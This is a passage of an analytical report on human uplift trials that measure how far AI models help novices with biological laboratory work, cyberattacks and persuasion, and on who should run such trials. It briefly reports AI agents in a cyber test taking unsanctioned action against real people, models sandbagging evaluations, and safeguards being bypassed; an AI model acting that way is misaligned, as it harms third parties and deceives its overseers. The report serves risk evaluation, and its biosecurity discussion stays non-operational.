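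That reading applies to a fairly narrow situation. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. The virus cannot reproduce on its own, and Active Site notes that it is generally easier to build than influenza. But an attacker might have much longer than eight weeks.

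The trial also shows a limit to the claim that one study can cover several firms. Righetti points out that once a team has recruited participants, giving them another model to use is simple. That is true if everyone can use every model, as they could here, and such a design is realistic because an attacker would not use only one company's models. But it cannot show whose model helped. To find that out, the team would have needed a separate group for each of the three developers, which would have taken about 300 people instead of 153 if the groups stayed the same size. A government can therefore learn about the general state of the technology from a pooled trial, but a company learns much less about whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

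### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their answers. The figures below are median predictions of the share of novices who would complete the core sequence.

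| Group | Forecast with AI | Forecast with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Hong and colleagues had also been too optimistic when they planned the trial, assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without.

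Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, although they warn that the groups were small. This is right for the success rates, but the virologists' medians were closer on how much the models would help. They imply an uplift ratio of about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply 2. The pooled estimate for the core sequence was 1.32. The virologists may therefore have had a better idea of what the models could add than of how badly novices would do. This comparison is rough, because a ratio of two medians can differ from what a typical forecaster believed.

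The survey also gives a rare measure of how much such a trial changes people's minds. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

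The forecast risk fell by only a tenth of a percentage point after the large trial, but the forecasters also came much closer to agreement. At first, a quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. The trial doesn't explain all of the agreement, because the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by the time they gave their later estimates.

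The forecasters' answers about future trials are probably more useful to a decision maker. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group completed the core sequence, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was then 0.7%, a little over twice the original figure. If half of the AI group succeeded, it was 1.3%. The estimated risk rises more slowly than the uplift, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. A government could use such answers to decide in advance which trial results would justify stricter safeguards.

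After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

### Why the models helped so little

Participants with AI did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of them never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model find what went wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

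One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing a job or watching others do it. Text is a poor way to teach that skill, which would also explain the popularity of videos. If this is right, better models may not make much difference.

A later study of the transcripts, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), points to another cause. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group had done worse. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, a planning problem that a good model should have been able to solve.

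In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made it look as if most had failed at the laboratory work. But many had requested several options, only some of which were right. The researchers checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked. The success rate among those people was 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) in the original analysis.

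The 41% figure may be too high an estimate for novices in general. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed even with a correct plan. But many participants did fail before their manual skill mattered. The transcripts also show that the models often gave wrong advice. According to the researchers, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, so a new trial could find more uplift. The forecasters had not seen this analysis when they predicted a 7% success rate for 2026, and their figure now looks rather low.

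SecureBio's scientists have also questioned how much protection tacit knowledge gives. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on attackers' lack of experience. They base this on their own years in laboratories. The Active Site trial supports them on cell culture, which more than half the control group managed without a teacher or AI. It supports them less on the whole sequence, which more than nine in ten participants in each group failed to complete.

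The transcript analysis is a good argument for independent trials. Two outside organisations examined conversations with models from three competing developers and corrected an important part of the original interpretation. A developer would normally have transcripts only for its own model, and would have commercial reasons to keep them private.

### Other independent groups

SecureBio also worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, on the largest independent study done on screen (Zhang and colleagues). Its scores appear earlier in the tables and examples on uplift ratios. The study ran at roughly the same stage of AI development as the Active Site trial and used many of the same models, but participants answered questions and wrote code instead of handling materials. Scale AI says this was partly a safety measure, since anyone who wanted to misuse the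 knowledge would still have to apply it in a laboratory.

Of the 57 novices, ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They worked through written tests over two months, with AI on some tasks and without it on others. The other 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and took the longer computing tasks. Most of the 47 did only one task, either with AI or without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

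Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This is impressive, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices' written answers came from just ten people. The study is stronger evidence that models help novices with such questions than that they make novices as good as experts.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. This finding concerns several companies, none of which had much reason to publish it. It is also relevant to the Active Site trial, where the classifiers were off. If ordinary users of the public versions met few obstacles, turning the classifiers off may have made less difference than it seems, at least in mid-2025.

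The two studies are more informative together than either is alone. Someone who read only the first would probably overestimate the danger, and someone who read only the second might conclude that the models knew too little to be dangerous.

RAND has taken part in this work for longer than most groups. In 2024 it published an exercise in which small teams planned biological attacks on paper, some with a language model and some with the internet only. The plans written with a model were not measurably better. However, the models had their ordinary safeguards and refused some requests, so the exercise could have missed what a less restricted model would have added.

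RAND's more recent biological work includes tests without human participants. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could choose and operate specialised biology software. The models managed many of the first steps, but not reliably. Such tests can help a team decide which tasks warrant a trial with human participants.

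Commercial laboratories also offer such tests. Signature Science (2026) says it designs ways to measure biological and chemical laboratory uplift. A market of such providers would give funders more choice, and an independent programme could hire one to run the laboratory while keeping control of the design and the results.

### Repeating the trial

The argument for a standing team depends on repeating trials, and so far there is only one large laboratory trial. Active Site has promised to repeat and refine its method, but it does not appear to have published results from a second trial since February 2026. The published evidence on novices in the laboratory therefore still concerns models from the summer of 2025. Trials every six months would have produced at least one more result by now.

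A second trial would benefit from what the team learned in the first. The researchers now know that novices found cell culture much easier than expected and assembling DNA much harder. They also know that counting completed steps shows differences that pass-or-fail scoring misses. They could give participants more training in using the models, to find out whether poor use was holding them back. And they have a measured baseline for novices without AI, which Righetti counts among the trial's main benefits because experts had disagreed about it so widely.

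Active Site may also study other questions. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to an AI safety research fellowship, lists three areas that the non-profit is considering: uplift for experts, specialised biological design tools, and AI-directed laboratory equipment. Expert uplift matters because trained people have fewer obstacles left to overcome, so a model might enable them to build a weapon earlier than it would a novice. But Righetti expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and judging whether a new design would work is harder than judging whether someone has followed an established procedure. He wants teams to start piloting such studies now.

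The Active Site trial is a precedent for pooled funding because it combined industry and philanthropic money. RAND's work on biological software drew on a group of philanthropic donors, and Lee and colleagues state that donors have no influence over RAND's findings. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom, and that the government is adding £100 million. The lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to prevent the use of AI to build biological weapons, so human trials could receive at most part of this money. But the companies' share alone is more than a hundred times what the Active Site trial cost.

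Funding alone will not keep a team together if its members can easily find work at the companies whose models they test. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. One move proves little, and developers benefit from hiring people who know how to run such studies. But an independent programme will have to give its researchers a reason to stay if its methods are to improve from trial to trial.

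## The case for government institutes as organisers

Whoever designs an uplift trial has to choose a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, and the people who know most about real attackers usually work for governments. An intelligence agency may know which step defeated an earlier attempt to make a weapon, or what equipment a particular group can buy. It can't share this with a non-profit laboratory and will rarely share it with a company. A public institute with security-cleared staff can use this information to choose the task, the participants and the time limit.

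The UK's AISI made a similar case for state evaluators in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024. Its tests start from a risk model, a description of the steps by which help from an AI model could lead to harm. Detailed risk models often require sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. AISI also pointed out that an evaluator without a conflict of interest can check companies' claims, and that repeated testing gives ministers advance warning of developments.

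A public institute doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it can test their models side by side. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

AISI also has a partial answer to the problem of timing. In 2024 it was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they produce a worrying result, AISI spends another week or two on manual testing. The top tier, reserved for models that give cause for concern, takes several weeks and can include a human uplift study. Choosing which result should trigger that study is difficult. By the end of 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, so a trigger based on that test would mean running a human uplift study every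 time.

### Keeping records for the whole industry

Vaccaro and colleagues want institutes to take on four tasks that involve keeping track of everyone's trials more than running them. They describe each task only briefly, so some of the detail below is inference.

A secure preregistration track would let a developer record its plan without making it public. Before collecting data, the developer would deposit the plan in a repository with controlled access, and independent methodologists would review it. They would need to see the task, the grading rubric, the number of participants, the result that would count as alarming and the planned analysis. Auditors could later compare the reported result with the plan.

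Such a review could have caught two weaknesses in Anthropic's 2025 trial of the Claude 4 models: the groups were very small, and no result could reach the upper limit. Anthropic preregistered its limits, but outsiders do not seem to have a record to check them against.

Review takes time, which developers lack just before a release, but they could register a protocol well in advance and reuse it for several models. AISI already does something like this with its own tests. It writes the method, the expected form of the headline claims and a draft report before it starts work on a new model, and has research directors and outside advisers comment on them.

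A confidential registry would hold the results, including unpublished ones. Developers would have to submit at least the scores for people alone, the model alone and people with the model, each with its uncertainty. They would also have to supply the rubric, the model version tested and the safeguards that were on, so that the scores could be interpreted. Some studies never become public, and four of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list came without scores. The registry would work best with preregistration, because the institute would then know about every study that had started and could ask what had happened to those that never reported a result.

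Pooling data would require more from developers, because the institute would need each participant's score and preferably the written plans too. With the plans, it could have one team of graders mark work from several companies against one rubric. Combining small trials would also let it detect smaller differences. By the standard formula, a trial comparing two groups of 10 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Four such trials together would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6. The trials would need to use the same task and similar control groups, which companies' trials so far have not done.

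Pooled results would also help show whether safe tasks predict performance on other tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues give two standards for a good proxy. Their main text requires it to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks, but their appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25, which would explain about 6% of the variation. The lower standard seems far too weak for deciding whether to release a model.

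Finally, institutes would run shared forecasting models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where each BM is a model's score on a benchmark and each β shows how much uplift changes with that score. The institute would estimate the βs from past human trials. A developer would then submit benchmark scores for each new model, and the institute would call for a human trial if the predicted uplift exceeded a preset level. Biology and cybersecurity would have separate formulas, because different benchmarks probably predict uplift in each.

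There is too little published evidence to fit such a formula reliably. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine uplift ratios from four tasks, and two of the nine describe the same Claude model on the same task. An institute could do better only if companies gave it their unpublished results, so the forecasts depend on the registry.

### Biology and cyber studies by public bodies

The strongest published result from AISI's human studies in biology comes from a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. AISI reported that the odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people using frontier models as for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

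AISI did not publish the success rates or the number of participants alongside this figure. Without the success rates, nobody can convert the odds ratio into an uplift ratio. If 10% of the control group wrote a feasible protocol, U would be about 3.4, but if 40% did, it would be about 1.9. If every protocol counts as an independent observation and the interval is the usual 95% one, its width implies at least about 130 protocols in each group. That would make the study much larger than Anthropic's trials and good evidence that models help people write feasible protocols.

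AISI's evidence from the laboratory is harder to judge. The institute reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It did not report how novices without a model did. More determined people may also use a model more and succeed more often for other reasons. Hong and colleagues found no relationship between model use and success in cell culture. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, went further, describing models as helping non-experts with laboratory work they could not previously do. Readers can't check that claim against AISI's published figures.

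The institute has published more detail about its cyberattack trial, which it commissioned RAND to run. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants who attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had no AI tools, and the other half had tools with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers studied novices and people with technical skills separately.

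Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, which suggests that the models taught basic skills or kept people motivated. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, so the trial partly measured the companies' safeguards.

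*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a three-day pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government. Ten employees who had never done laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. A chemical test then found proinsulin in samples from three people with the model and two without.

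Readers can infer almost nothing about the size of any uplift from a difference of one person, and experts had helped participants who got stuck. The team's observations in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* are more useful. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video told volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. Some participants who used o1 lost time reading its long answers.

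The Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies should aim for rich description and that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for them. Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, demand 95% statistical power. Close observation is the better way to learn where a model helps or misleads people, but a government deciding whether to require stronger safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is. The Los Alamos team's plan for future work could provide both. The team suggests one or more large experiments, possibly run by a consortium, from which researchers would develop automated tests for later models.

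### Comparing AI with expert persuaders

AISI's work on persuasion, which matters for fraud and political manipulation, has involved far more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. The researchers came mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford, and AISI funded the work.

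In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned to a person or a model and weren't told which. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved them.

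| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters is calculated from their experiment alone, in which its lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching included practice against the AI and a chance to see what it would have written in their place. The debaters matched only a model that the researchers had limited to human speed and length, about 55 words every 92 seconds. Without those limits, the models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words.

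In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of human persuaders. They found no lasting effect on donations from either.

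This study compared people alone with models alone. No group of persuaders worked with AI, so it was not a human uplift study in the strict sense. The result still matters for uplift, because someone who wants to influence strangers by text can replace human persuaders with a model. The study also shows that a public institute can compare companies openly. Hackenburg and colleagues named the six models they used, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by contrast, AISI does not say which company made which model.

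### International guidance and the American centre

To make trials comparable, institutes will have to agree on how to run them. The obvious forum is the international network that nine countries and the European Union formed in November 2024. Its members include the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In July 2026 they met in Seoul to work on shared methods.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from the same month, covers only automated evaluations, which the network chose because new evaluators will probably start with them. It advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose existing tests that fit, draw out a model's full ability and check automatic grading against human judgement. It expressly excludes human uplift studies and refers readers to RAND for advice on designing them. The network may cover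 other methods later.

Some of the advice would also suit human trials, especially the recommendation to use the same rubrics and graders when comparing models. The network also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. But it does not say how many participants a trial needs, what a control group may use or how much uplift should cause concern. The institutes have not yet published a common standard for human studies, which they are supposed to provide.

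The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until June 2025 it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and Vaccaro and colleagues still use that name when they propose it as a host for preregistration. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart, AISI, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found it less capable than the leading closed American models. NIST also drafted the guidance on automated tests that the network's document builds on.

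CAISI does not appear to have published a human uplift study or set up a registry of studies by others. Its visible work is testing models directly and writing guidance on measurement. For now, the American government seems to take part in human studies mainly through its national laboratories, such as Los Alamos.

### Consent, mandates and staff

An institute without legal powers can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it often lacks the access needed to retrain models for testing. A registry would have the same weakness. Companies with embarrassing results could stay out, so the results the institute saw would be more reassuring than the full set.

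Supporters can reply that studies of released models need no special permission. This works well for persuasion, where the public versions did what the researchers asked, but less well for cyberattacks and biology, where safeguards interfere with the testing. Studying only released models also gives up the chance to act before release. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested and works with developers to fix the weaknesses. A law could also require companies to take part.

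Political mandates are another worry, because governments want AI companies to invest and a new minister can change an institute's priorities. The UK and the US both removed "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025. The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name, and now presents its work as supporting confident adoption of AI.

So far these changes have not stopped the work. All of AISI's human studies described here appeared after its change of name. Biological and cyber threats are matters of national security, which makes them fairly safe topics under most governments. Research on political persuasion is more at risk, because a governing party may dislike the results or want to use the methods. A registry must last many years to be useful, so it would be safer with a fixed budget and a legal duty to keep records than as one of an institute's many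 projects.

Companies would also have to trust the institute to keep their secrets. AISI limits access to named people who need the information, and uses code names for companies and pre-release tests. But a store of every developer's dangerous protocols would be an attractive target. By September 2026, AISI had also disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. This was a containment failure, not a document leak, but developers could reasonably ask for an outside security review before handing over their plans.

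A shortage of staff may limit institutes most. They compete with companies for researchers, and few people have run a large laboratory trial. AISI regards human studies as too slow and demanding to cover every dangerous ability, and most of the work it published in 2026 concerns automated tests and the behaviour of AI agents.

An institute can get around part of this shortage by choosing the question and paying an outside team to run the trial, as AISI did with RAND. The institute then needs a few people who can write a good contract and judge the results, while the outside team recruits participants and runs the sessions. Outsourcing doesn't make the trial much faster. When RAND published its cyber results in May 2026, the newest models in the study were more than nine months old.

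## The case against making human studies routine

Sceptics think human uplift studies should be occasional projects, not a normal step in releasing a model. Hardly anyone argues that researchers should stop running them, and some sceptics have run such studies themselves. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos team concluded that laboratory trials are not practical for every new release. The team also thought that one trial could not serve as a lasting baseline, because even a change in a model's interface could alter how much the model helps.

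### Trials take longer than model releases

The Active Site trial added two new models while it was running, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months after the last session. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, which nobody in the trial had used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published the same month as the results, describes the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. It mentions a trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund, apparently this one, but only as a study without results yet. Seven months later, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still drew on trials of GPT-4 and of models from mid-2025.

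A model released during a trial does not necessarily spoil it. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study by Zhang and colleagues, who gave participants access to it and found that this had no significant effect on the results. But only 11% of participants used the new model, so the study provides little evidence about one of the strongest models it included.

Companies can also change a model without announcing it. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that the same public model began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version. If every participant gets an update at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a changing product instead of one model. If only some participants get it, people in the same group are no longer receiving the same treatment. A company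 can prevent both problems by keeping a fixed copy available throughout the study, though the public may no longer be using that version when the results come out.

The participants and their tools change as well. One interviewee pointed out that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would have had more practice with AI. Many ordinary tools that a control group might use now contain AI. One solution is to let the control group use older models and measure only what the newest one adds, but this can hide a large cumulative change. If each of five successive models raises performance by a factor of 1.4, no single trial will look alarming, yet performance with the fifth model will be more than five times the starting level. Researchers would therefore need to keep a group without any AI, even after working without AI is no longer realistic.

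Righetti's answer, in his essay for METR, is to use benchmarks for each release and check them with a trial about every six months. The delay would be predictable but would remain. If every trial took as long to publish as Active Site's, the newest published evidence would always be between six and twelve months old, counting from the trial's last session. Giving companies and governments the main results privately within a month would reduce that age to between one and seven months for them.

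His idea of a continuous trial would shorten the wait further but leave fewer participants for each model. If Active Site had divided its 153 participants between the four frontier models that came out during its trial, each model would have had about 19 people using it and 19 in a control group. A continuous trial could show that uplift was rising over a year, but it could not rule out harmful uplift from an individual model.

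Righetti's condition that a release be reversible is also hard to meet, because even a company that tightens its filters after a worrying result cannot withdraw instructions that users have already saved. Righetti accepts that his plan fails if the stakes between trials are too high or the trials are too far apart. A twice-yearly schedule therefore suits models that improve in small steps and stay on the company's servers, but not open-weight models or a model whose benchmark scores are far above those of any model in the last trial.

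### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

If benchmark scores could predict uplift, most releases would not need a trial. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression for this, but it has little evidence to draw on. They list only nine uplift ratios, from four different tasks, and nobody knows how a ratio on one task translates into a ratio on another.

Two of the tasks have only one ratio each. Drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon has three, if the two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet count as one, and reconstructing a virus also has three. The regression therefore has at most three data points for any one task. A formula with a constant and two benchmarks would normally fit any three points exactly, so there would be no way to tell from the fit whether the formula was wrong.

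The six usable data points also cover only four models, all from Anthropic, and each ratio is imprecise. On the weapons plan, the plausible range for Claude Opus 4's ratio is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest of the three ratios.

Laboratory work has even less data. The Active Site trial supplies one usable data point, and the Los Alamos pilot, with five people in each group, is almost too small to count as a second. With a trial every six months, collecting ten points would take about five years. According to Righetti, models overtake experts on most benchmarks within months, so the benchmarks in the formula would probably have changed several times by then. To keep the old trials usable, researchers would have to run the old models on each new benchmark, which they could do only if developers kept those models available.

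Righetti also observes that many benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across subjects, and more data would not necessarily fix this. When two benchmarks rise together, researchers cannot use a regression to tell which one matters for uplift. This is a minor problem while new models resemble old ones, but it makes predictions unreliable for a model that is unusually strong in one subject, such as one trained specially for biology.

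The results from Zhang and colleagues show that a model's own score can be only loosely related to what people achieve with it. Models alone did much better on the molecular biology test than on Humanity's Last Exam, but novices with AI did slightly better on the exam, though some of them had found its questions online. This compares different tasks, whereas the regression would compare models on the same task, so the results are a reason for caution about the regression but do not refute it.

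A model might also deliberately underperform in testing, which researchers call sandbagging. Vaccaro and colleagues mention this as a weakness of benchmarks in general, but it would be especially damaging to their forecasting plan, because an artificially low score would produce a low prediction, and then nobody would run the trial that might have exposed the error.

The Los Alamos team's plan to derive automated tests from a few large trials is a more promising way to use benchmarks. Each test would use text, audio or video to reproduce a moment when a model helped or misled people. To catch mistakes like the imaginary red buttons, a test could show a model a picture of real equipment and check the instructions it gives. Another could give a model Active Site's inventory and ask it to choose the materials for assembling DNA.

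These tests would need fewer trials than a regression, because each one checks a step at which researchers have watched people fail. They would not measure the size of the uplift, but if a new model passed tests that earlier models had failed, there would be good reason to run another trial. For now, benchmark results are better evidence that a trial is needed than that one is unnecessary.

### How many participants a trial needs

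Critics also object that human studies are too small to settle anything. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, not all of them about misuse, had a median of 110 participants, or about 55 in each of two groups. Whether that is enough depends on the success rates that researchers expect and the statistical power they want. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

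n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value of z₂ is 1.282 for 90% power and 1.645 for 95% power.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The first factor is about 8.57, the sum in square brackets is 0.393 and the squared difference is 0.0467. This gives about 72 people per group, close to the team's figure of approximately 75. The table shows how much the result changes at 6.6%, the control group's actual success rate.

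| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 40.4% | 2.1 | 90% | about 75 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 33.0% | 5 | 95% | about 45 |
| 6.6% | 21.6% | 3.3 | 90% | about 90 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 90% | about 350 |
| 6.6% | 8.7% | 1.3 | 90% | about 2,700 |

Hong and colleagues had planned to detect roughly a doubling, and 75 people per group would have been enough at the success rate they expected. At the rate they found, detecting a doubling takes nearly five times as many. They calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate with AI of about 12% at this baseline) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%).

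A fivefold rise, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give, is much easier to find. At the 95% power they ask for, the formula gives about 45 people per group, so the Active Site trial was easily large enough. (The approximation is rough when successes are this rare. A control group of 45 would contain only about three, so a careful team would recruit a few more people.)

Forecasts of the danger help show which effects are worth detecting. A rise in the success rate from 5% to 25% led the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues to double their estimate of outbreak risk. Detecting a rise that large with 95% power takes about 65 people per group, fewer than Active Site had. But the forecasters expected a success rate of only 11% with AI in 2030. If the control group stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 700 people per group to detect the difference with 90% power.

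A trial of Active Site's size can detect a change big enough to alter most people's view of the danger, but not gradual improvement from one year to the next. The objection about size is therefore weak if the team says in advance which effect it is looking for and later reports which effects it has ruled out. A government that would act on an effect as small as a doubling needs a much larger trial or a more sensitive measure of success.

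Researchers can also learn more from the same number of people. The Los Alamos team recommends dividing a procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the previous one. In the Active Site trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, which prevented about 45% of the control group from attempting production. Giving those people ready-grown cells would have produced more data on the later task, but the trial would not have tested everyone on the whole sequence.

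The Los Alamos team also wants tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI. Three of the five people in its own control group finished, so the uplift ratio could not have exceeded 1.7. A harder task leaves room for a large ratio, but if AI does not help much, it risks almost nobody in either group succeeding, as happened in the Active Site trial.

The team's rule of thumb for sample size, which does not involve statistical power, is that the group with AI should be about as large as the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the group should have at least 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. This reasoning is loose, because at a true success rate of 1%, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing even one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes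 about 300 people.

### Whether novices are the right people to study

The largest biological trials by independent groups recruited novices, and some sceptics think novices will be the last group that a model makes dangerous. A trained biologist can ask a model precise questions and recognise wrong answers, and has fewer obstacles left for it to remove. Past attackers fit this argument. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with scientific training, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US Army biodefence researcher.

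The main reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose the ratio is 1,000 to one and a member of either group is equally likely to want to cause mass deaths. A biologist would then have to be 1,000 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. Biologists may well have that advantage today, when a novice's chance of completing an attack is close to zero, but they would lose it if models raised that chance substantially. A programme needs both kinds of study, because expert studies should give the earlier warning and novice studies show when the danger has spread to a much larger group.

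There is little evidence on how much more experts gain from AI than novices. OpenAI's 2024 study included 50 experts and 50 students. With the model, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these gains were too uncertain to show that experts benefit more. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience with biology or with AI changed how much the models helped with cell culture, but all their participants were near-beginners, so the result is weak evidence about specialists. Zhang and colleagues tested experts only without AI.

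Experts also differ from one another more than novices do, so two small groups of them can be unequal by chance. A crossover design reduces this problem. Each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order, and the researchers compare each expert's two results. The two tasks must be equally hard, though, and what people learn on one must not help them with the other. Matching tasks is probably harder for original research than for test questions.

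A trial may also test the wrong route to a weapon. As one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. This is correct, but it also applies to benchmarks and red-teaming, which cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing skills that several routes share. Most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that success at Active Site's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus. This gives some support to Active Site's choice of tasks, although it is opinion rather than measurement.

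Participants may also be bad at using AI. In the Active Site trial, their use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure use. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete beginners would probably show little uplift at first but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Another interviewee complained that studies often confuse how well people use a model now with how well they would use it after a few more years of practice. A company deciding on a release needs to know both, especially if it is going to publish the model's weights.

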